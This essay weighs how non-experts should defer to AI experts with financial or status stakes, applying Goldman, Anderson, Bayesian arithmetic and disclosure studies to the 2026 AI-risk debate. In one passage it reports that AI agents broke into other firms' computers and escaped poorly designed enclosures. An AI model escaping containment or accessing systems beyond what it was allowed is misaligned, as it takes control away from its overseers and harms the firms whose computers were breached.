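# Rational Deference to Experts Who Have a Stake in the Answer

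## The problem a non-expert faces when the experts have a stake

A person defers to an expert when they move their belief toward the expert's because the expert holds it, rather than because they have checked the reasons. Everyone does this with doctors, engineers and weather forecasters. Deference is harder to justify when the expert gains or loses by what others believe, as almost every prominent expert did in the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for slower development and warned that AI agents might take over the internet within six months to a year. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the call within nine hours. Others with money in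 AI dismissed the danger. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the supplier of chips to much of the industry, put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at "0%". In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun, a celebrated AI researcher with a new company, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

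A non-expert cannot settle the dispute over AI risk by looking into it, because the arguments depend on how AI systems behave and how well their makers can control them, which takes years to learn. Outsiders also cannot examine some of the evidence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and outsiders have no access to unreleased models. The event in dispute has not happened either, and *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) answers the question of how reasonable the fears are with "No one knows." Most people rely on journalists to sort such claims, but the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time concedes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025) that reporters often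 lack the competence to assess directly what experts tell them.

### What counts as a stake

A stake is anything an expert gains or loses depending on what others believe about the question, such as money, a job, status, or a position taken in public. Financial stakes include shares, salaries and grants, while status stakes include reputation, standing within a community, and having been right. Everyone would lose from an AI catastrophe, but that is not a stake in this sense, because it gives an expert a reason to get the answer right rather than a reason to have others accept a particular answer.

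On this definition, it is hard to find anyone prominent in the AI debate without a stake. Company leaders have shares to sell and rules to influence. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports the view of analysts and former government evaluators that the companies wanted public favour and a hand in setting their own safety rules, while investors waited for them to list on the stock market. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for years. Whether safety warnings profit a company on balance is a disputed question of fact.

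Sceptics who run AI firms are in the same position. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company because of demand for AI chips, which a slowdown would threaten. LeCun's case is more tangled because his financial interest matches his public position. His start-up, AMI Labs, is based on his view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for it while calling Musk's rival company xAI a failure (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). If investors came to think that language models would soon be powerful enough to threaten anyone, they would have less reason to accept his view or fund his company.

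Safety charities have a stake too. LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement strongly interested in the risks of AI. He also points out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder close to the movement. The marriage doesn't prove that anyone is dishonest. But a charity that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose donors, and much of its purpose, if people stopped expecting one.

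Many academics own no shares in anything relevant, but they still have a stake because they need grants. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observes in *Experts* (2001) that a research community competing for funds may get into the habit of exaggerating how strong its evidence is, especially to outsiders. This can bias claims about AI in either direction, since scholars who study its present harms compete for attention with those who study extinction.

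Governments also have a stake. AI has driven much of recent American economic growth, and President Donald Trump, who has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms, called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. Chinese authorities dismissed the same warnings as fearmongering, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). The two governments are racing each other, yet they agreed that nobody had reason to slow down, and each had its own reason to want people to believe that.

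### The novice and the two experts

Goldman gave the general problem its standard form. He traces it to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use against either expert, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to make a judgement. Goldman asks whether the novice can be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

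Much turns on what makes someone an expert. Goldman distinguishes being one from having the reputation of one. A real expert holds a large body of true beliefs about the field and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. The novice sees only the reputation, and has to work back to the rest from five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments the two experts exchange. The novice can seldom judge the premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered.
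2. Agreement from other experts. Numbers add weight only where the others reached their views at least partly on their own, and Goldman proves that an expert who merely copies another adds none.
3. Appraisals by third parties who know the field, including the degrees, posts and prizes they have conferred.
4. Evidence of interests and biases. If the novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on, the novice should put more trust in the rival.
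5. Track records. A claim that only an expert could assess when it was made may later become plain to everyone, as a predicted eclipse does on the day.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, but he is guarded about the whole list and calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

In the AI dispute, several of these sources of evidence are of little help. Prizes do not favor either side: LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply concerned about the risks LeCun thinks overblown. Interests do not clearly favor one side either. Goldman noted that two opposing expert witnesses often both have compromising interests, so interests help a juror choose only when there is a real difference between them. A track record on extinction is impossible to collect, because nobody would be left to record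 that the pessimists had been right. But the public is better off than Goldman's juror, who has no chance in court to look up the witnesses' past testimony, because AI experts have published many smaller predictions that anyone can compare with what happened.

### Anderson's criteria

If voters cannot judge the science behind a policy, it is hard to see how the policy can be both well informed and democratic. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that voters need only judge whom to believe. She thinks a citizen with a high-school education and access to the Web can do this by checking three things about a speaker and one about the field.

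Anderson's tests of a speaker are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Expertise rises from laypeople to scientists in other fields, then to those who publish research in the field, and finally to its leaders. Conflicts of interest count against a speaker's honesty, as do past fraud, selective use of data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means answering to other researchers by sharing data, submitting work to peer review before taking it to the press, and replying to refutations. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to the whale, and the denier repeats the original sentence. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still see that the denier has not replied.

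The last check is whether the trustworthy experts agree, which a citizen can learn from literature reviews, surveys of researchers and the reports of scientific academies. Anderson advises suspending judgement until there is a consensus. The method works well on climate change. Anderson found the information it requires in the first few results of a Web search, including a survey of research papers in which three quarters accepted human-caused warming, the rest took no position, and none rejected it.

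AI is a harder case, partly because nearly everyone does badly on the conflict-of-interest test. That test is also at odds with the test of expertise. Anderson's ladder ranks people higher for major grants and leading positions, but the most advanced AI systems belong to a few companies, and the people at the top of the ladder are often on those companies' payrolls. The test of responsibility is more useful. When Huang says that those who warn of doom must have "ulterior reasons", he questions their motives without addressing their argument. LeCun does address the evidence when he says that the AI agents that broke into other firms' computers in 2026 did what their makers had asked, and escaped because their enclosures were badly designed. A non-expert can see that he does so without knowing whether he is correct. The companies that issue warnings do poorly on another part of the same test,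 because they have taken their case to the public in essays and posts on X, and some of it concerns models that outside researchers cannot study. They may have good security reasons for restricting access, but a non-expert cannot judge whether they do.

Suspending judgement is also less satisfactory here than Anderson's account suggests. It is sound advice about what to believe, but a legislature has to decide what to do while experts still disagree, and waiting for consensus is in effect a choice to let development go on.

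### Three ways a stake works

A stake can lead an expert to lie. People make this accusation most readily, and it is probably the easiest of the three to act on, because a liar says one thing in public and writes or does another in private.

Experts with a stake are probably more often sincere but biased than lying. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly. Her reputation with them depends on strong testimony in the current trial, so her opinion may shift in the defence's favour without any intent to deceive. If the payments are disclosed, the jury knows that this might have happened but not how far her opinion has moved, and she may not know either.

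Selection can skew opinion in a field without distorting anyone's judgment, through who enters the field, who stays, and which questions get studied. Suppose 100 honest and careful researchers know enough to judge, and 20 of them think an AI catastrophe likely. If 15 of those 20 go to work in AI safety, and 5 of the other 80 do so for unrelated reasons, a survey of safety researchers will find that three in four think catastrophe likely, compared with one in five of all the informed researchers. Selection also happens when people leave. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause in development, the company's staff became very slightly less worried on average. In selection, the belief leads to the stake. LeCun has a stake in his start-up, but by his own account he left Meta because he already thought language models were a dead end.

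The three are hard for an outsider to tell apart. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could come from concealment, some from generous assumptions made in good faith, and some from companies paying only for studies of drugs they expected to do well. A reader who knew the cause would know how to respond. If an expert is probably lying, testimony that serves the expert's interest is weak evidence. If the expert's judgement is slanted, it is still some evidence once the reader allows for the slant. If selection explains the gap, each expert's reasons may be as good as anyone's, but the number of experts on each side is unreliable evidence.

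One expert's bias shows up by contrast with a colleague who does not share it. If a whole field leans the same way, there is no such colleague, and several of Goldman's sources of evidence become less reliable at once. Agreement among experts may reflect their shared bias. Third parties who vouch for an expert's competence trained in the same field, and Goldman points out that credentials largely certify agreement with those who award them. The two rival experts a novice hears may disagree on details but share the bias. Critics from neighbouring fields may spot it, but they compete for the same money and recognition, so the novice must weigh an accusation from people who also have a stake. Anderson's remedy is variety, since researchers with different training, methods and kinds of evidence check one another's biases. This helps only to the extent that the variety exists, and selection tends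 to reduce it.

Non-experts could respond in four ways, each of which has serious defenders. They could believe interested experts, but less than others; refuse to defer to them at all; rely only on experts without a stake; or ask for arrangements that make opposed experts test each other's claims. The choice depends partly on facts. If stakes in medicine, tobacco and climate science distorted expert claims only a little, a discount may be enough, but not if they made those claims useless. It also matters whether AI companies gain or lose by warning of catastrophe, because a warning deserves more credit when it goes against the speaker's interests. If AI experts with a stake give the same answers as those without, excluding the interested ones would change little. And if one camp's forecasts have so far come true more often than the other's, a novice can use that as evidence without settling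 anyone's motives.

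## The case for believing interested experts, but less

A mechanic who tells a customer that the brakes need replacing will earn money if the customer agrees. Most people take the advice as some reason to worry, but a weaker one than the same advice from a friend who fixes cars as a hobby. According to the mildest of the four responses, we should treat AI experts with a stake in the answer similarly, giving their testimony less weight but still some.

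It is hard to know how much to discount an interested expert's word. Goldman's rule about interests helps a novice decide which of two experts to trust more, but not how much more, and it doesn't help when everyone the novice hears has a stake. Probability theory offers a way to quantify the discount.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is gravely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert then warns that it is. How far the listener should change their mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the technology is dangerous divided by the probability of the warning if it is safe. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

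Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert with no stake warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. The warning is 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. An expert who sells protection against the danger gains by warning, and might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the listener should move only to 14%. An expert who loses money or standing whenever people believe the warning might warn with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. The ratio is then 25, and the listener should move to 74%.

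If every expert must either warn or deny the danger, the same figures also show what a denial is worth.

| Expert | Chance of warning if dangerous | Chance of warning if safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Of the three experts, the one who gains by warning is the most likely to raise the alarm when there is a danger. That expert's warnings are poor evidence because so many of them are false alarms. So it is more useful to ask whether an expert with a stake would have said the same thing if there were no danger than whether they would tell us if there were one.

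Every warning in the table raises the listener's belief, including the one from the expert who profits. A stake can lower the likelihood ratio to 1, which makes the testimony worthless, but pushing it below 1 would take something much stranger than self-interest. Critics of both camps in the AI debate overlook this. If safety-minded companies profit from fear, that is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but not a reason to think AI is safe. Likewise, the fact that Jensen Huang sells chips doesn't make AI any more likely to be dangerous.

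The weak point is the false-alarm rate of 0.6, which nobody can look up. If the true rate for the expert who gains is 0.3, the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If it is 0.85, the estimate should hardly change, rising to just under 11%. Past cases where interested experts made claims and the facts later came out, as in drug trials, can narrow the range, but a listener who knows only that the expert has a stake doesn't know which rate to use.

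### When the stake points the other way

An expert who gives a warning against their own interest provides the strongest evidence in the table, much stronger than that of an expert with no stake. Speakers expect to be harmed if people believe a statement against their interest, and this deters most false ones. Courts use the same reasoning when they admit certain second-hand statements on the ground that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them.

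Goldman's rule needs a small repair to account for the direction of an expert's interest. Suppose an expert with no stake denies a danger, while an expert who would lose by a warning warns of it. A novice who trusts the unbiased expert will side with the denial. But multiplying the two likelihood ratios puts the odds of danger at about 5 to 8, or 38%, nearly four times the novice's starting probability. If the second expert instead gains by warning, the same arithmetic gives 4%, and the rule is right. Goldman should probably be read as allowing for this difference, since he writes of interests that "might lie behind" an expert's claims, and an interest in silence cannot lie behind a warning.

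Often the listener can't tell whether a speaker gains or loses by a claim, as when the head of an AI company calls AI dangerous. Suppose the listener thinks these equally likely. Averaging the two rows then gives a 0.7 chance of a warning if the danger is real and 0.31 if it is not, so the listener should raise their probability of danger to 20%.

The 20% figure is far below 44%, the midpoint between 14% and 74%, because people who gain by warning do most of the warning. On these figures, someone who has just heard a warning should be about 90% sure that it came from an expert who gains by it. A listener who assumes that a warning from inside an industry must be against the speaker's interest will therefore overreact badly. The direction of a stake matters at least as much as its size. Learning the direction would move the listener from 20% to either 14% or 74%, whereas halving the false-alarm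 rate of the expert who gains would only raise the 14% to 25%.

Experts can also benefit from seeming candid. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research in which managers who released bad news about their companies' future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. Someone who expects to gain credibility this way has a motive to make statements that seem to be against their interests. The test is whether the speaker would end up worse off after counting everything they gain from seeming honest, which is harder to judge than whether the statement sounds embarrassing.

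### Experts who repeat other experts

Interested warnings are weak evidence individually, but enough of them can add up if they are independent. On the figures above, five such warnings have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise the listener's probability to 46%, almost exactly as far as one warning from an expert with no stake. If the warnings are not independent, their ratios cannot simply be multiplied.

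Goldman's proof that copied opinions add nothing makes the condition exact. Let X be the event that one expert endorses a claim H, and Y the event that another does. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together breaks into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand factor measures how much weight the first expert's word carries alone. The other factor measures how much the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, both probabilities in that factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who echoes the first expert 80% of the time, or 40%, provided the echo is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second expert adds weight only if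 they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

In the example, one disinterested warning brings the listener's credence to 47%. A second warning raises it to 88% if it comes from someone who looked into the matter separately, but even a thousand more warnings from reflectors leave it at 47%. For the same reason, Goldman would not give creationism more credence even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, since he takes creationists to depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

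Two experts in one field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. For this reason, Goldman rejected the philosopher John Pollock's proposal that novices assume experts are independent until something suggests otherwise. The same problem affects both camps in the AI dispute. Colleagues at one company share a source of information as well as an employer, and researchers supported by one funder are in a similar position.

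The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls Goldman's claim the "non-independence principle", denies that it holds in general, and argues that the formal proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the dispute in Portuguese by Alves and Posselt, explains that the probabilities in the proof are subjective. They measure how strongly it is rational to believe something on given evidence, and learning that someone defers to an expert can itself be evidence. Coady's example is a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record all accept tomorrow's forecast, a newcomer has more reason to accept it too, because they may be good at picking forecasters even though none of them knows any meteorology.

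Coady calls the ability to pick out experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists merely accepted the conclusions of a few colleagues, they would be making an informed choice about whom to believe, and a layperson would still have good reason to side with the majority.

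Coady is right about the forecaster, but the example refutes only the looser idea that an opinion adds nothing if its holder got it from someone else. It does not refute Goldman's formula. Suppose a listener hears a warning that is equally likely to have come from the expert with no stake or the one who gains by warning. The listener should give the warning a 21% chance of being true. A colleague who knows nothing about the technology, but knows which experts are honest, then repeats the warning, and would have kept quiet had it come from the profiteer. The listener can now raise the probability to 47%. In Goldman's formula the colleague is not a reflector, because honest experts' warnings are true more often, so the colleague is over three times as likely to repeat a true warning as a false one.

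However, the colleague's support can only establish that the first expert is honest, so it can never raise the listener's confidence above 47%, and a second colleague with the same knowledge adds nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives a general rule that explains both parts of the case. An additional opinion counts only to the extent that the listener could not have predicted it from the opinions already heard, so the colleague's approval counts only if the listener was unsure whether the colleague would approve of the expert.

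Barnett illustrates the rule with an example about chickens. Dawn tells a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut, and each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely. The millions were certain to agree because they all used the same method, so their shared judgment is no stronger evidence than Dawn's.

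Agreement among experts who share a stake, like agreement among experts who share a method, can be weak evidence. If a chip company's executives predictably agree with their chief that fears of AI are overblown, their agreement adds little, and the same is true when a safety charity's staff predictably agree that the fears are justified. The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding autonomously and having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Colleagues with the same employer may well decide autonomously but still share a perspective.

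### How much an interested expert can convey

The experts discussed so far have only warned or denied. Real experts give figures and dates, and a stake undermines a precise claim more than a rough one. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982 with a model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. In the model, an expert knows a quantity that a listener wants to know. The listener does best by believing the right figure, but the expert wants the listener to believe a somewhat different one.

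Suppose an expert is reporting a level of danger on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely beforehand. The listener wants to believe the true figure, while the expert wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points higher, and each minds a miss in proportion to its square. Exact numbers are then useless. If the listener took them at face value, the expert would add 10. If the listener foresaw this and subtracted 10, the expert would add 20, and the inflation would never settle.

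Two vague words can still convey information. If "low" means anything under 30 and "high" anything above it, the listener's best guess is 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high". An expert who knows that the danger is 20 wants the listener to believe 30. "High" would overshoot to 65, so the expert does better with "low", which is true, even though it leaves the listener's guess slightly below the truth. The expert is honest because the only available lie would exaggerate too much. With a gap of 5 points between the two parties' aims, three words can carry information, but with a gap of 25 or more, none can. A narrower gap allows more precise messages and leaves both sides better off, so a conflict of interest hurts the expert too.

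So a listener should round off what interested experts say. Huang's "0%" becomes "low", and Dario Amodei's six months to a year becomes "soon". The rounding should also be uneven. In the example, "low" covers 30 points of the scale and "high" covers 70, because the expert is biased upward. A reassurance from someone inclined to alarm is a statement against interest, and it narrows the range of likely answers far more than an alarm does.

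The model makes assumptions that don't fit public life well. Crawford and Sobel's listener knows exactly how far apart the two parties' aims are, and Cain points out that they never consider a listener who doesn't. Their expert is also purely selfish, while doctors, auditors and scientists usually care to some extent about doing the job properly. Experts who care about this, or who fear being found out, should reveal more than the model allows. Listeners can learn still more from rival experts with opposite aims, which is part of the case for making experts test each other.

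### Whether listeners discount correctly

Everything above assumes that listeners know about an expert's stake and adjust for it sensibly. The usual policy for helping them is disclosure, on the theory that people who know about a conflict will allow for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

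Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The task was to value six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27, with an average of $18.16. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that the values lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and in one of those groups a bold note under the suggestion disclosed this to the estimator.

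| Average result | Adviser wants accuracy | Adviser wants high guesses, estimator unaware | Adviser wants high guesses, estimator aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's payoff per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

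Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest gave figures about $3 above their own private estimates when the conflict was secret, and about $7 above when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, a difference that could have been chance. Cain offers two explanations. Advisers who expect a discount may inflate their figures to cancel it out, as in the spiral that makes exact numbers uninformative in the cheap-talk model. Or they may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned. In the terms of the earlier example, revealing a stake can raise the adviser's false-alarm rate.

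The evidence of harm to the estimators is weaker than the evidence of exaggeration. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often happened to be closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimator's guess less accurate. The informed estimators' average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but their errors were large because the guesses varied widely.

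Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment to deal with this, with 261 people and four houses near the university whose sale prices participants could estimate fairly well. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average price of $236,137 when they kept it secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it, compared with about $204,000 from advisers who wanted accuracy. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one direct repeat of the published version, by the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah in 2019, as a success. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosing, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more, guess higher or guess less accurately. There is good evidence that disclosure makes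 advisers exaggerate more, but not that it leaves listeners worse off.

Other experiments find that disclosure can improve advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, reports a series of studies in which disclosure raised or lowered bias depending on what advisers considered normal in their profession. When they thought that clients should come first, disclosing a conflict reminded them of that norm. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), which takes reputation into account, objects that the coin-jar advisers faced no consequences for dishonesty, and people lie more when that is the case. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, they say, bias is often unintentional, and in those cases the listener has no deliberate lie to detect.

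That reply seems right for AI too, if most interested experts are sincere. But reputation matters more in public debate than it did among anonymous students, and a prominent scientist who exaggerates for years may eventually lose credibility. The coin-jar results probably overstate how much public experts inflate their claims, and they are weaker evidence of how well the public corrects for it.

People often fail to discount biased advice even when they know which way it is biased. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. This made no detectable difference to how strongly the suggested figures influenced their answers. People also exempt experts they know from suspicion. Cain cites research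 on patients who accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general but could seldom imagine that their own doctor was affected.

Listeners can also overcorrect. In six experiments, Sah and Feiler (2020, *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*) gave people demonstrably good advice and all the information they needed to see that it was good. Those whose adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest were still more inclined to look for another adviser. In other settings, disclosure can raise an adviser's standing. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018, *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*) found that blog readers may take a short, clear disclosure as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Some people stop trusting the advice but follow it anyway, which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018, *Insinuation Anxiety*) traced to a fear that refusing would look like an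 accusation.

These errors don't cancel out, because different people make them in different situations. In each case, listeners treat the disclosure as a mark of candour or guilt, when it should prompt them to ask about probabilities. Suggested numbers also pull people's estimates toward them, which is a reason not to hear the expert first and adjust afterwards. A listener will probably do better to decide beforehand how likely someone in the expert's position would be to make the claim if it were false.

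### What a reader learns from a disclosure

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a careful reader can learn from a good disclosure. It ranks the most important ways to protect AI systems from theft, attack and misuse, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI models for their developers and for governments, and two of those three are founders with equity in the company. Another co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

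The disclosure is unusually specific. It lists the recommendations that could enlarge each company's market, including auditing protocols and specifications for "red-teaming" (simulated attacks) for Irregular, and permission rules for AI agents for Watertight. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, according to the disclosure. Readers can compare this information with the results. Five of the ten priorities that participants ranked as most important are on the list of recommendations that could benefit an author's company. Red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

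So the reader knows the direction of the stake and which part of the paper it affects. That is much more informative than a line saying that some authors work in industry. But the statement covers only four authors. Another works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products, and a reader has to notice that in the list of affiliations. Disclosure also can't show how the ranking would have come out if people with nothing to sell had designed the workshop.

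Gekker and colleagues also describe how RAND, the research institute that employs several of them, tried to guard against bias. It gave the full disclosure to reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations and asked them to look for signs that the disclosed interests had influenced the work. The paper justifies this by citing research showing that reviewers who know about conflicts scrutinise a manuscript more closely. However, *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a large study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and elsewhere, which found that disclosures had no effect on journal reviewers' recommendations, even when authors had declared a conflict, or on seven other ratings of quality. RAND's explicit instructions to look for bias may have made its reviewers more alert than ordinary ones,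 but knowing about a conflict is evidently not enough to change how even experts read a paper.

The disclosure also doesn't show whether the belief or the stake came first. If the co-founder of Watertight AI started the company because he already thought agents needed monitoring, a reader who trusts the recommendation less because of the disclosure is discounting good evidence.

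## The case against deferring at all

Discounting an expert's opinion because they have a stake in the answer assumes that the opinion is at least some evidence. Some people think non-experts should judge whether AI is dangerous by examining the arguments, not by weighing anyone's opinion. Others think nobody's opinion is much evidence on this question, because no one has observed an AI catastrophe or anything like it.

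### Judging the argument instead of the arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, often meet the objection that company leaders talk about danger to attract investors. They answer it in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whether talk of danger makes or loses a company money has no bearing on whether the danger is real. We can learn a little from an executive's motives about how far to trust the executive, but very little about how a machine smarter than people would behave. They think some cynicism is fair. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then left it out when he listed AI's dangers to Congress in 2023.

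*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* notes that Hinton puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, while LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, take the opposite view. It advises readers to compare the arguments and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. It does conclude from the disagreement that the field is immature. Immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. But AI companies make more powerful systems every year without understanding their inner workings, as if physicists could grow ever larger bombs without understanding matter.

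This is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but a weaker reason for alarm, because an immature field can also be wrong about what to fear. Yudkowsky and Soares don't entirely ignore who is making the argument either. They point out that academics, a Nobel laureate and the late Pope have all voiced concern without any corporate incentive to do so, which is relevant only if it matters who is speaking.

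C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, objected to people who assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly, a habit he called "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he says that you can only find out whether a sum is right by working through it yourself. The wishes of whoever did the sum may explain a mistake, but only once you have found one. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a further distinction. All beliefs have causes, and some of those causes are reasons, but the Bulverist thinks that he has reasons and that his opponent's beliefs are merely caused.

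Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" is Bulverism, and so is dismissing his argument because he sells chips. But C. S. Lewis's rule still allows us to discount a claim because of the speaker's stake when the speaker offers only their word, since there is then no argument to check.

### When the speaker stops mattering

Yudkowsky made the general case in an earlier essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent make equally surprising claims about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist more. Then both present full, equally good technical arguments, and the references check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist's advantage almost disappears.

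Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is evidence for the claim because it is a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In probability terms, the argument "screens off" the expert. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. An observer who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If the observer then sees the sprinkler running, the chance rises to 90%, and knowing that it is night makes no further difference.

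If Yudkowsky's formula applies, a speaker's stake matters no more than their credentials, and an argument from a company founder is worth as much as the same argument from someone with nothing to gain. But the formula applies only to a listener who understands the arguments and has all of them, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and may judge a step in the reasoning by intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He considers the remaining reliance slight. That may be true for a listener who is nearly an expert, but a novice lacks much more of that knowledge and intuition.

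The reasons an expert leaves out are a bigger problem when the expert has a stake, because the expert chooses which reasons to show. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A laboratory test goes badly 60% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it is not. An expert shows the listener two bad results. If the expert ran only those two tests, the results are four times as likely when the danger is real, and the listener should raise the estimate to 31%. But if the expert ran ten tests and showed only two bad ones, the listener has learned only that at least two of the ten went badly. That is almost certain if the danger is real and 85% likely if it is not, so the listener should raise the estimate to just under 12%.

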